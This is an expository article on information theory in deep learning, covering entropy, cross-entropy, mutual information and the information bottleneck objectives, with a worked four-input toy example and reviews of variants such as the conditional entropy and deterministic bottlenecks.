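# Information bottlenecks, cross-entropy and uncertainty in deep learning

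## What do entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. A deep neural network used as a classifier outputs a probability for every category. Engineers usually train it by adjusting its parameters to lower the cross-entropy, which measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels in a set of examples. Cross-entropy belongs to information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. So does the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999 as the principle that an internal representation should keep what is relevant to the label and drop the rest of the input. Researchers have since turned this principle into several training objectives whose formulas look quite different. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal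 (2020) argued in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* that these objectives reduce to one term for error and one for compression, and that cross-entropy training already lowers the error term.

Their argument needs only a handful of quantities, all of them averages of surprises or differences between such averages.

### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of an event with probability $\rho$ is minus the logarithm of that probability:

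$$h(\rho) = -\ln \rho .$$

An event that was certain to happen has surprise 0, a fair coin landing heads has 0.693, and a one-in-ten event has 2.303. Surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The definition uses a logarithm so that the surprises of independent events add when their probabilities multiply. For example, two heads in a row have probability 1/4 and surprise 1.386, twice that of a single head. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*, give this additivity as Shannon's reason for choosing the logarithm. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

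Entropy is the average surprise of a random quantity. For a label $Y$ with possible values $y$,

$$H[Y] = \sum_y p(y)\,\bigl(-\ln p(y)\bigr).$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is to someone who knows only the probabilities of its values. It is zero when one value is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when all $k$ possible values are equally likely.

In a toy problem, the input $X$ is one of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each with probability 1/4, and the label $Y$ is 0 or 1. Inputs $a$ and $b$ have label 1 with probability 0.9, and $c$ and $d$ with probability 0.1. The inputs could be four photographs, each labelled by many annotators, one in ten of whom disagrees with the rest. The two labels are equally common overall, so $H[Y] = \ln 2 = 0.693$.

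Someone who sees the input can do better than that. Conditional entropy is the average surprise that remains:

$$H[Y\mid X] = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\bigl(-\ln p(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

The remaining entropy is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.325$ for each of the four inputs, so $H[Y\mid X] = 0.325$. Kirsch and colleagues call this the label uncertainty. No model can remove it, because it is a property of the problem. One annotator in ten dissents, so even a perfect classifier is wrong a tenth of the time.

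Conditional entropy averages over $X$ as well as $Y$. Kirsch and Gal complain that papers often leave this unclear. A single observation can increase uncertainty, but the average over all possible observations never exceeds the original entropy. Suppose one patient in a hundred has some disease, so that the entropy of the diagnosis is 0.056 nats. A positive result on a mediocre test may raise the probability of disease to one half, and the entropy for that patient then rises to 0.693 nats.

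### Cross-entropy and divergence

Everything so far uses the true probabilities. A classifier has its own, and they may be wrong. Write $p$ for the true distribution of the label and $q$ for the distribution that the classifier outputs. The cross-entropy is the average surprise when the outcomes follow $p$ but the surprises come from $q$:

$$H(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\bigl(-\ln q(y)\bigr).$$

In training, each example contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label attached to that example, and the average over examples estimates this sum. (Notation varies in the literature. Some authors write $H(X,Y)$ for cross-entropy, while others use it for the joint entropy, the uncertainty about $X$ and $Y$ together.)

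The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $q$ falls short of $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise from using $q$ when the true distribution is $p$. It is named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, whose 1951 paper "On Information and Sufficiency" is the reference in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback–Leibler information*.

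The three quantities fit together in one line. Since $-\ln q = -\ln p + \ln (p/q)$, multiplying by $p(y)$ and summing over the labels gives

$$H(p\,\|\,q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

Cross-entropy is entropy plus divergence. What makes the identity useful is that the divergence is never negative. The proof takes one fact about logarithms, that $\ln t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Apply it to $t = q(y)/p(y)$:

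$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right) \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0 .$$

So the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy, and the two are equal exactly when $q = p$. Better training can reduce the divergence, but it does not change the entropy.

In the toy problem, for example, the true probability of label 1 given input $a$ is 0.9, so the entropy of the label given $a$ is 0.325.

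| Classifier's probability of label 1 | Cross-entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.441 | 0.116 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.144 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.368 |

Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities a classifier assigns, while accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. If a label is correct nine times out of ten, a classifier that gives it a probability of 0.99 is as accurate as one that gives it 0.90. But the first classifier has a higher cross-entropy, because its surprise is 4.605 in the one case in ten where the label is wrong.

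The bound holds if $q$ is a probability distribution, whose values sum to one. Kirsch and Gal state the general version, in which $q$ may be any non-negative function and the lower bound changes with the sum of its values. For example, doubling every value of $q$ lowers the cross-entropy by 0.693 without improving any prediction. Neural classifiers satisfy the condition because their last step, the softmax function, rescales the outputs to sum to one.

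The divergence is also not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping the two distributions can change its value. If the true probability is 0.9 and the forecast is 0.5, the divergence is 0.368. Swapping them gives 0.511. If a classifier gives probability zero to a label that sometimes occurs, both the divergence and the cross-entropy are infinite.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning a second quantity:

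$$I[X;Y] = H[Y] - H[Y\mid X].$$

In the toy problem it is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$ nats. That is how much the input reveals about the label, on average. The measure is symmetric, so the label reveals exactly as much about the input. The symmetry is easier to see in a second formula, which *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) takes as the definition:

$$I[X;Y] = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} .$$

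Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. It cannot be negative, because no KL divergence can be, and it is zero only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

The mutual information, 0.368, equals the divergence found earlier for the classifier that outputs 0.5. They match because a forecaster who ignores the input and always reports the overall frequency of each label has an average cross-entropy of $H[Y]$, which exceeds the achievable minimum, $H[Y\mid X]$, by the mutual information. So $I[X;Y]$ is the most that looking at the input can reduce the average loss, compared with reporting the base rates.

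The conditional mutual information $I[X;Y\mid Z] = H[Y\mid Z] - H[Y\mid X,Z]$ is the information $X$ adds about $Y$ when we already know $Z$.

For continuous quantities, such as the activations inside a network, integrals replace the sums. Most of the algebra still holds, but entropy loses some of its meaning. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* notes that entropy can then be negative and that it changes with the units of measurement. This causes serious difficulties when minimising it. The toy problem is discrete, so it avoids them.

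### A representation between input and label

A deep network computes its output in stages and can be split at any of them. The part before the split, the encoder, turns the input $X$ into a list of numbers, the representation $Z$. The part after it, the decoder, turns $Z$ into label probabilities. In one experiment, Kirsch and colleagues used the 256 activations of the final layer of a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, as $Z$. Their decoder was a single linear layer from $Z$ to the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. An encoder can be random. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the same photograph yields a different $Z$ each time.

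Their probabilistic model for all this is a product of three factors,

$$p(x,y,z,\hat y) = p(x,y)\;p_\theta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(\hat y\mid z),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The middle factor contains $x$ but not $y$. That is the assumption on which the rest of the theory leans: $Z$ depends on the label only through the input. It may look odd, given that engineers use labels to train the encoder. But those labels act on the parameters. Once the parameters are fixed, the encoder computes $Z$ from the photograph alone, and whoever holds the photograph learns nothing further about its label from $Z$. In symbols, $I[Y;Z\mid X] = 0$.

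A limit on every representation follows. The information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $Y$ splits up in either order:

$$I[Y;Z] + I[X;Y\mid Z] \;=\; I[X,Z;Y] \;=\; I[X;Y] + I[Y;Z\mid X].$$

The last term is zero, which leaves

$$I[X;Y] = I[Y;Z] + I[X;Y\mid Z].$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so $I[Y;Z] \le I[X;Y]$. This is the data-processing inequality, and it means that a representation never carries more information about the label than the input does. The remainder, $I[X;Y\mid Z]$, is the information about the label that the encoder lost. This loss adds to the decoder's uncertainty, since $H[Y\mid Z] = H[Y\mid X] + I[X;Y\mid Z]$. When the loss is zero, $Z$ is sufficient for $Y$ in the statistical sense. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) uses this connection to motivate the bottleneck.

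Encoders can still be useful, because the inequality concerns only how much information is present, not how hard it is to extract. The raw pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about its category as any later layer of the network, yet a linear decoder applied to pixels does poorly. Much of an encoder's value comes from rearranging information so that a simple decoder can use it, which mutual information does not measure.

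### Representing the four inputs

In the toy problem, we can write down encoders directly. If an encoder has no randomness, then $H[Z\mid X] = 0$, so the preserved information $I[X;Z]$ equals the entropy of $Z$.

An encoder that keeps all four inputs distinct has $I[X;Z] = \ln 4 = 1.386$. Another merges $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$, so $Z$ has two equally likely values and $I[X;Z] = \ln 2 = 0.693$. A constant encoder maps every input to the same value, so $I[X;Z] = 0$. The table also includes an encoder that merges the wrong pairs, $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$.

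| Representation | $I[X;Z]$ | $I[Y;Z]$ | $H[Y\mid Z]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs apart | 1.386 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$ | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| $a$ with $c$, $b$ with $d$ | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Keeping the inputs separate and merging those with equal label probabilities both give the maximum information about the label, 0.368. The merged version keeps only half as much information about the input, because it discards the differences between $a$ and $b$ and between $c$ and $d$, which are irrelevant to the label. Merging the wrong pairs compresses the input just as much, but each value of $Z$ then combines an input that favours label 1 with one that favours label 0, so the decoder can do no better than a coin flip. The amount of compression alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a representation.

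These figures were easy to calculate because the example gives the true probabilities, which a real training set doesn't include. If each photograph appears in the training set once, with one label, the label uncertainty computed by counting is exactly zero, however ambiguous the photographs are, so counting could not recover the 0.325.

Two questions about real networks remain. How do the objectives that researchers minimise, cross-entropy and the various bottleneck formulas, relate to one another and to the quantities defined above? And what can we learn from a trained network's outputs about how unpredictable the labels are, how far to trust a single prediction, and whether an input resembles anything in the training data?

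## What does the information bottleneck ask of a representation?

Of the four encoders in the toy problem, the one that merges $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$ looks best, because it keeps all 0.368 nats about the label and half as much about the input as the encoder that keeps everything apart. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) turned this kind of judgement into an optimisation problem. One of its examples was speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so someone who needs only the words can compress a recording much further than someone who must reproduce the sound. Applying rate–distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, to this case requires a distortion function, a rule for how bad each error is, and nobody knows the right one for speech. Tishby and colleagues replaced the distortion function with a second variable,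 the label $Y$, whose choice determines what counts as relevant in $X$.

### The objective

In its constrained form, the problem is to find the random or deterministic encoder that preserves the least information about the input while keeping at least $r$ nats about the label:

$$\min_{p(z\mid x)} I[X;Z] \quad\text{subject to}\quad I[Y;Z] \ge r .$$

The information bottleneck penalizes the preserved information $I[X;Z]$ because this is the lowest average number of nats per input needed to specify $Z$ when many inputs are coded together. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that Hans Witsenhausen and Aaron Wyner studied nearly the same problem in 1975 for a different purpose.

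Constraints of this kind are awkward to handle, so Tishby and colleagues moved the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\beta$:

$$\min_{p(z\mid x)} \; I[X;Z] - \beta\, I[Y;Z].$$

The multiplier acts as an exchange rate: one nat about the label is worth $\beta$ nats about the input. (Later authors wrote the objective with other terms, and the next section asks how much that changes.)

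At $\beta = 2$, the encoder that keeps all four inputs apart scores $1.386 - 0.736 = 0.650$, the merged encoder scores $0.693 - 0.736 = -0.043$, and the constant encoder scores 0. Lower is better, so the merged encoder narrowly wins. It beats the constant encoder only when $\beta$ exceeds $0.693/0.368$, or about 1.88. The encoder that keeps all four inputs apart scores worse than the merged one at every $\beta$, because it retains an extra 0.693 nats of information about the input that doesn't help predict the label.

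### Minimal sufficient statistics

In statistics, a lossless summary is called a sufficient statistic. If someone flips a coin a hundred times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias. In the present notation, $Z$ is sufficient for $Y$ when $I[Y;Z] = I[X;Y]$. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The complete record of flips is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal because it can't be computed from the number of heads. In the toy problem, the full and merged encoders are both sufficient, but only the merged one is minimal.

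When all variables are discrete, a minimal sufficient statistic minimises $I[X;Z]$ among the representations that keep all of $I[X;Y]$. Finding one is the constrained problem with $r$ at its maximum. Exact sufficiency is very strict. If the probability of label 1 were 0.90 for $a$ and 0.89 for $b$, a sufficient statistic would have to keep them apart, even though merging them would remove 0.347 nats of information about the input and lose less than 0.0001 nats about the label.

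According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, the bottleneck relaxes the classical notion of minimal sufficiency by accepting a representation that loses some information about the label and by allowing the encoder to be random. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (Alomrani, 2021) notes that the solutions approach minimal sufficiency as $\beta$ grows without limit. Tishby and colleagues described this limit as "arbitrarily detailed quantization", which is a little misleading. Even slight distinctions survive if they matter to the label, but the objective still penalizes irrelevant ones at every finite $\beta$.

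According to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), for continuous inputs the equivalence holds in only one direction, and minimising the bottleneck objective has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics.

### Solving the discrete problem

Adding the constant $\beta I[X;Y]$ to the objective changes no solution and makes it easier to read:

$$I[X;Z] + \beta\, I[X;Y\mid Z], \qquad I[X;Y\mid Z] = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\, D\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\bigr).$$

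The second term is the label information that the encoder lost. It equals the average divergence between the label probabilities given the input and those given its representation. The problem therefore determines the distortion function, which has to be chosen separately in rate–distortion theory.

Tishby and colleagues showed that an optimal encoder must satisfy three equations at once:

$$p(z\mid x) = \frac{p(z)}{N(x)}\, e^{-\beta D(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z))},$$

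$$p(z) = \sum_x p(x)\,p(z\mid x), \qquad p(y\mid z) = \frac{1}{p(z)}\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(x).$$

Here $N(x)$ makes the probabilities for each input sum to one. The first equation assigns an input mostly to values of $Z$ whose label probabilities resemble its own, and does so more sharply when $\beta$ is larger. The other two follow from the rules of probability. The equations don't give a closed-form solution, since each depends on the others, but they suggest an algorithm that starts with some encoder, computes $p(z)$ and $p(y\mid z)$ from it, uses those to compute a new encoder, and repeats.

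In the toy problem with $\beta = 2$, we start from the merged encoder, whose two values of $Z$ have label-1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Input $a$ has divergence 0 from the first and 1.758 from the second, so the exponential factors are 1 and $e^{-3.516} = 0.030$. After normalising, the new encoder sends $a$ to the second value 2.9% of the time. By symmetry, it also sends each of the other inputs to the value with the higher divergence 2.9% of the time. This rate rises to 4.1% and 4.8% in the next two rounds and settles at 5.4%.

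This noisy encoder scores $-0.082$, which is lower and therefore better than the $-0.043$ for clean merging. Its occasional errors remove 0.210 nats of information about the input and only 0.086 nats about the label. This improves the score even though each nat about the label counts twice as much as a nat about the input. Noise can therefore be part of the optimum, at least by this measure.

Each step of the algorithm minimises the same quantity with the other distributions held fixed, and that quantity can't fall below zero, so its value converges, though not necessarily to the best solution. If we start from the constant encoder, every value of $Z$ has the same label probabilities, so all divergences are equal and the encoder never changes.

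The method also needs the true joint distribution of inputs and labels. Tishby and colleagues assumed this distribution was known, but a real training set doesn't provide it.

### The trade-off curve

Solving the problem for every $\beta$ traces a curve in what Tishby and colleagues called the information plane, with $I[X;Z]$ on the horizontal axis and $I[Y;Z]$ on the vertical. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this curve as the border between feasible and infeasible pairs, so no encoder lies above it. The solutions for the four inputs are as follows.

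| $\beta$ | Share of inputs sent to the wrong value | $I[X;Z]$ | $I[Y;Z]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% (same as constant) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 16% | 0.254 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.483 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.658 | 0.358 |
| no limit | 0% (clean merging) | 0.693 | 0.368 |

The curve rises and flattens, so the first nats about the input give the most information about the label. Its slope at each point is $1/\beta$. The slope can't exceed one, because $I[Y;Z]$ never exceeds $I[X;Z]$, so Tishby and colleagues were wrong to write that the curve leaves the origin with infinite slope. Here the slope starts at 0.64. Beyond 0.693 nats the curve is flat, because there is nothing more to learn about the label.

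At $\beta = 1.7$, clean merging scores 0.067, worse than the constant, while the noisy encoder scores $-0.012$, which is better. The threshold of 1.88 therefore applies only to the three encoders compared earlier. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied when at least one encoder beats the constant. None does when $\beta \le 1$, again because $I[Y;Z]$ cannot exceed $I[X;Z]$. They also proved a sufficient condition based on a subset of inputs whose labels are unusually predictable. For $a$ and $b$, it gives a threshold of $1/0.64$, or about 1.56.

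Noisier labels raise the threshold. Wu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Accuracy stayed at chance below $\beta = 3.25$, so in practice a badly chosen $\beta$ can look exactly like a network that has failed to train. For two equally common classes, their condition gives a threshold of about 2.8. Some difference is expected because the theory assumes exact mutual information and an unrestricted encoder, and their networks only approximated both.

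Richer problems have several such thresholds. When the input and the target are jointly Gaussian, the optimal representation is a noisy linear projection of the input. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe how this projection gains dimensions one at a time as $\beta$ rises. A direction of the input enters the representation once $\beta$ exceeds $1/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the share of the direction's variance that the target leaves unexplained. In their example, the shares are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the directions enter at $\beta$ of about 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10. The curve stays smooth even at these values, where the number of dimensions jumps.

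### When the input determines the label

The curve is smooth only because the labels are noisy. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) derived the curve for noiseless labels in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. Suppose all the annotators agree, so that $a$ and $b$ always have label 1 and $c$ and $d$ always have label 0. Every encoder satisfies $I[Y;Z] \le I[X;Z]$ and $I[Y;Z] \le H[Y]$. At each value of $I[X;Z]$, some encoder reaches the smaller of these limits, so the curve consists of two straight pieces. It rises from the origin with slope one to a corner at $(H[Y], H[Y])$, here $(0.693, 0.693)$, and is flat after that.

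Varying $\beta$ no longer explores this curve. For any $\beta > 1$,

$$I[X;Z] - \beta I[Y;Z] \;\ge\; (1-\beta)\, I[Y;Z] \;\ge\; (1-\beta)\, H[Y],$$

and a representation that simply copies the label attains the bound. So $\beta = 1.1$ and $\beta = 100$ have the same solution, the corner. Below 1 the constant encoder wins. At exactly 1 every point on the slope ties, so the objective can't single one out. Removing the compression term altogether leaves a tie along the flat piece, where an encoder may keep everything. (Kolchinsky and colleagues put the weight on the compression term, so their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here.)

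Their second result is more damaging to the idea that the bottleneck finds good representations. An encoder that outputs the correct label with probability $\alpha$ and a blank otherwise keeps $\alpha H[Y]$ nats about the input and the same amount about the label, so it lies on the curve. By varying $\alpha$ we can reach every point on the slope, although the encoder has learned nothing about how inputs resemble one another. If a compressed representation of animal and kitchen photographs has to group equally common classes together, mutual information gives no reason to group border collies with golden retrievers rather than with teapots.

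This situation is common. In most classification datasets each input appears only once, so within the training data it determines its label. Kolchinsky and colleagues also showed that the difficulties approximately persist when the labels are slightly noisy, with all the solutions lying near the corner.

They repaired the first problem by squaring the compression term and maximising

$$I[Y;Z] - \lambda\, I[X;Z]^2 .$$

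On the slope, where both informations equal $s$, the objective is $s - \lambda s^2$, which peaks at $s = 1/(2\lambda)$. Each point on the slope now has its own $\lambda$. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, the solution in the noiseless toy problem keeps 0.5 nats.

They tested both objectives on MNIST, 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, using a network with a two-unit noisy bottleneck. The original objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, with about 8 nats preserved; ten tight clusters, one per digit, at the corner; and a single cluster containing all the images. The jump to a single cluster came at a $\beta$ of about 2.2 instead of the predicted 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation. With the squared objective, the number of clusters fell gradually from ten to one as $\lambda$ rose.

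The clusters had no evident meaning. One solution put 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and all the other digits in a third, and other runs with the same $\lambda$ grouped the digits differently. Squaring makes the whole curve reachable, but choosing a useful representation on it requires a criterion besides these two mutual informations.

### Reading a deep network this way

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed that the layers of a deep network perform successive rounds of this compression. Each layer has a position in the information plane, and by the data-processing inequality, a deeper layer can't have more information about the input or the label than the one before it. They hypothesised that the layers of a typical network form a path near the optimal curve, and that going deeper resembles lowering $\beta$. They also hypothesised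 that the best places for layers are just past the thresholds where new clusters appear.

They also argued that a network must compress in order to generalise to new data. They based this on a bound for the error in estimating $I[Y;Z]$ from $n$ examples. The bound grows with the number of values $Z$ can take and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so a compact representation has a better guarantee. This is a reason to expect compression to help, but it doesn't show that compression is necessary, because the actual error can be small even when the worst-case bound is large.

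Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed all this as a hypothesis and reported no experiments. Researchers later disputed whether ordinary training compresses at all. Kolchinsky and colleagues found a limit on the hypothesis that can be derived without measurements. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its last layer determines the label, and so must every earlier layer. Every layer therefore carries the full $H[Y]$ and lies on the flat part of the curve. Deeper layers may compress more, but they lose no information about the training labels.

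### Other measures of usefulness

Mutual information is only one way to measure how useful a representation is. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026), a decision-maker sees $Z$, chooses an action and incurs a loss that depends on the true label. The paper measures the usefulness of $Z$ by how much seeing it lowers the expected loss, which decision theorists call the expected value of sample information. It still measures compression by $I[X;Z]$.

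If the action is to state label probabilities and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, this value equals $I[Y;Z]$, and the objective reduces to the original bottleneck. Other losses give different values. Suppose the decision-maker must name a label and loses 1 for each mistake. In the toy problem, the merged representation cuts the error rate from 0.5 to 0.1, so its value is 0.4. If two equally likely inputs instead have label-1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, merging them loses 0.063 nats of information about the label but doesn't increase the expected loss, because the best guess is label 1 for both inputs.

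The alternating algorithm can be adapted by replacing the divergence in the exponent with an expected loss. Kamatsuka and Yoshida ran it on a problem with three inputs, three numerical labels and two values of $Z$. At about 0.25 nats of preserved information, the encoder optimised for mutual information mapped the third input to the first value 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the encoder optimised for squared error. As with the original algorithm, they could prove that the objective converges, but not that it reaches the global minimum.

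## Are the competing bottleneck objectives really different?

Since 1999, researchers have proposed several alternatives to $I[X;Z] - \beta I[Y;Z]$. One replaces the preserved information, $I[X;Z]$, with the entropy of the representation. Another penalises only the information the representation contains about the input beyond what the label gives. Papers also differ in whether they maximise or minimise, and in which term they weight. Kirsch and colleagues used an information diagram to split every formula into the same few non-overlapping pieces, and showed that most of these differences then disappear.

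### The information diagram

An information diagram looks like a Venn diagram in which the area of each variable's circle is its entropy. The total area covered by two circles is the variables' joint entropy, and the overlap is their mutual information. Conditioning on a variable removes the area inside its circle, so $H[Y\mid Z]$ is the part of the label circle outside the representation circle.

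Three overlapping circles form seven areas. For a classifier, the area $I[Y;Z\mid X]$ is zero because the encoder receives only the input. Kirsch and colleagues call the result a Mickey Mouse diagram. The input circle is the head, and the label and representation circles are ears that overlap only inside it. The other six areas are listed below, with their values for two representations of the four inputs.

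| Area | Meaning | All four apart | $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H[Y\mid X]$ | Label uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| $I[Y;Z]$ | Preserved relevant information | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| $I[X;Y\mid Z]$ | Label information the encoder lost | 0 | 0 |
| $I[X;Z\mid Y]$ | Redundant information | 1.018 | 0.325 |
| $H[Z\mid X]$ | Randomness in the encoder | 0 | 0 |
| $H[X\mid Y,Z]$ | Uncertainty about the input that remains | 0 | 0.693 |

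The last five areas make up the diagram apart from the label uncertainty, and four of them (all but $H[Z\mid X]$) make up the input circle. They add up to 1.386 in both columns, as they should. The figure 0.325 appears twice in the merged column only because the example is symmetric: guessing the merged representation from the label is exactly as hard as guessing the label from the representation. (Names vary here too. Kirsch and colleagues use "residual information" for the label information that the encoder lost, but some authors use the same phrase for the redundant information.)

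We can always read equalities off the diagram. Three variables have seven entropies, one for each variable, one for each pair and one for all three. These seven numbers fix the seven areas, and every conditional entropy or mutual information is a sum of areas. An identity between such quantities is therefore just two ways of adding up the same areas. Kirsch and colleagues take the general version of this from Raymond Yeung, who proved in 1991 that information quantities behave like a signed measure on sets, where "signed" means that an area may be negative.

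Inequalities need more care because areas in the Venn diagram can be negative. A region can be smaller than one of its parts if the rest of the region has negative area. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips and $Z$ records whether they differ. Then $I[X;Y] = 0$, but $X$ and $Z$ together determine $Y$, so $I[X;Y\mid Z] = 0.693$. The area common to all three circles must therefore be $-0.693$, which means the circles for $X$ and $Y$ have to overlap even though $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

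For discrete variables, only this central area can be negative. It equals $I[Y;Z] - I[Y;Z\mid X]$, and in a classifier the second term is zero, which leaves $I[Y;Z]$. No area is then negative, and we can read off inequalities as well. For example,

$$I[X;Z\mid Y] \;\le\; H[Z\mid Y] \;\le\; H[Z],$$

because each region contains the one before it. For a continuous representation the equalities survive, but $H[Z\mid X]$ can be negative and the inequalities can fail.

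### One error term and one compression term

The original objective penalises $I[X;Z]$, the overlap of the input and representation circles. That overlap contains $I[Y;Z]$, which the objective also rewards. Separating the two parts gives

$$I[X;Z] = I[Y;Z] + I[X;Z\mid Y].$$

Substituting this into the objective and collecting the two terms in $I[Y;Z]$,

$$I[X;Z] - \beta I[Y;Z] = I[X;Z\mid Y] - (\beta-1)\,I[Y;Z].$$

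Since $I[Y;Z] = H[Y] - H[Y\mid Z]$, this equals

$$I[X;Z\mid Y] + (\beta-1)\,H[Y\mid Z] - (\beta-1)\,H[Y].$$

The last term is the same for every encoder, so dropping it doesn't change which encoder has the lowest score. Nor does dividing by $\beta - 1$, provided that $\beta$ is above 1. What remains is the canonical form of Kirsch and colleagues:

$$H[Y\mid Z] + \beta'\, I[X;Z\mid Y], \qquad \beta' = \frac{1}{\beta-1}.$$

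The first term, the decoder uncertainty, measures error and can't fall below the label uncertainty, which is 0.325 in the toy problem. The second term measures compression and penalizes only information that the label doesn't account for.

At $\beta = 2$ the weight $\beta'$ is 1, and the two forms score the encoders as follows.

| Representation | $H[Y\mid Z]$ | $I[X;Z\mid Y]$ | Original score | Canonical score |
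|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four apart | 0.325 | 1.018 | 0.650 | 1.343 |
| $a$ with $b$, $c$ with $d$ | 0.325 | 0.325 | −0.043 | 0.650 |
| The same, with 5.4% errors | 0.411 | 0.200 | −0.082 | 0.611 |
| $a$ with $c$, $b$ with $d$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

The canonical score is always higher by 0.693, which is $H[Y]$, so the ranking is identical. At other values of $\beta$ the scores also differ in scale, but the ranking is still the same.

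The same change in $\beta$ affects the new weight $\beta'$ much more when $\beta$ is close to 1. Raising $\beta$ from 1.1 to 1.2 halves $\beta'$ from 10 to 5, but an increase of 0.1 near $\beta = 100$ barely changes it. As $\beta$ grows without limit, $\beta'$ approaches zero, leaving only the error term.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed minimising

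$$I[X;Z\mid Y] - c\,I[Y;Z].$$

This is the second line of the derivation above with $c$ in place of $\beta - 1$, so the conditional entropy bottleneck is the original objective with its weight shifted by one, as Fischer noted. An earlier preprint had no adjustable weight, which is equivalent to setting $c = 1$, or $\beta = 2$.

Fischer arrived at the formula from a target called the minimum necessary information, a representation with

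$$I[X;Z] = I[Y;Z] = I[X;Y].$$

Such a representation keeps all the label information and nothing else, so both $I[X;Y\mid Z]$ and $I[X;Z\mid Y]$ are zero. One argument for the conditional form is that it doesn't minimise and maximise the central area at the same time. Another is that redundant information has a natural zero, at which no further compression is possible without losing label information. A preserved information of 0.693 nats, by contrast, is hard to judge without knowing $I[X;Y]$.

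Noisy labels weaken the second argument. In the toy problem, the steepest slope of the trade-off curve is 0.64, so a representation carries at most 0.64 nats about the label for each nat about the input and cannot reach the target. Even clean merging, the minimal sufficient representation, has 0.325 nats of redundant information. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the encoder was wasteful.

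If the input determines the label, the target is the corner of the trade-off curve and an encoder can reach it. Fischer recommended $c = 1$ for this case, expecting that other weights could make two ways of computing the preserved relevant information disagree:

$$H[Z] - H[Z\mid Y] \quad\text{and}\quad H[Y] - H[Y\mid Z].$$

But these are equal for every encoder because mutual information is symmetric, so only approximations to them can differ. With exact quantities and noiseless labels, every $\beta$ above 1 leads to the same corner, so every positive $c$ does too.

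### The deterministic bottleneck

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, made a more substantial change. Preserved information measures the cost of communicating between the input and the representation. They were interested in the cost of storing the representation, which is its entropy, and so they minimised

$$H[Z] - \beta I[Y;Z].$$

For clustering, where $Z$ is the number of the cluster that an input belongs to, $H[Z]$ is related to how many clusters there are.

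The proof runs as before. The representation circle splits into $I[Y;Z]$ and $H[Z\mid Y]$, so

$$H[Z] - \beta I[Y;Z] = H[Z\mid Y] - (\beta-1)I[Y;Z],$$

and for $\beta$ above 1 the minimisers are those of

$$H[Y\mid Z] + \beta' H[Z\mid Y].$$

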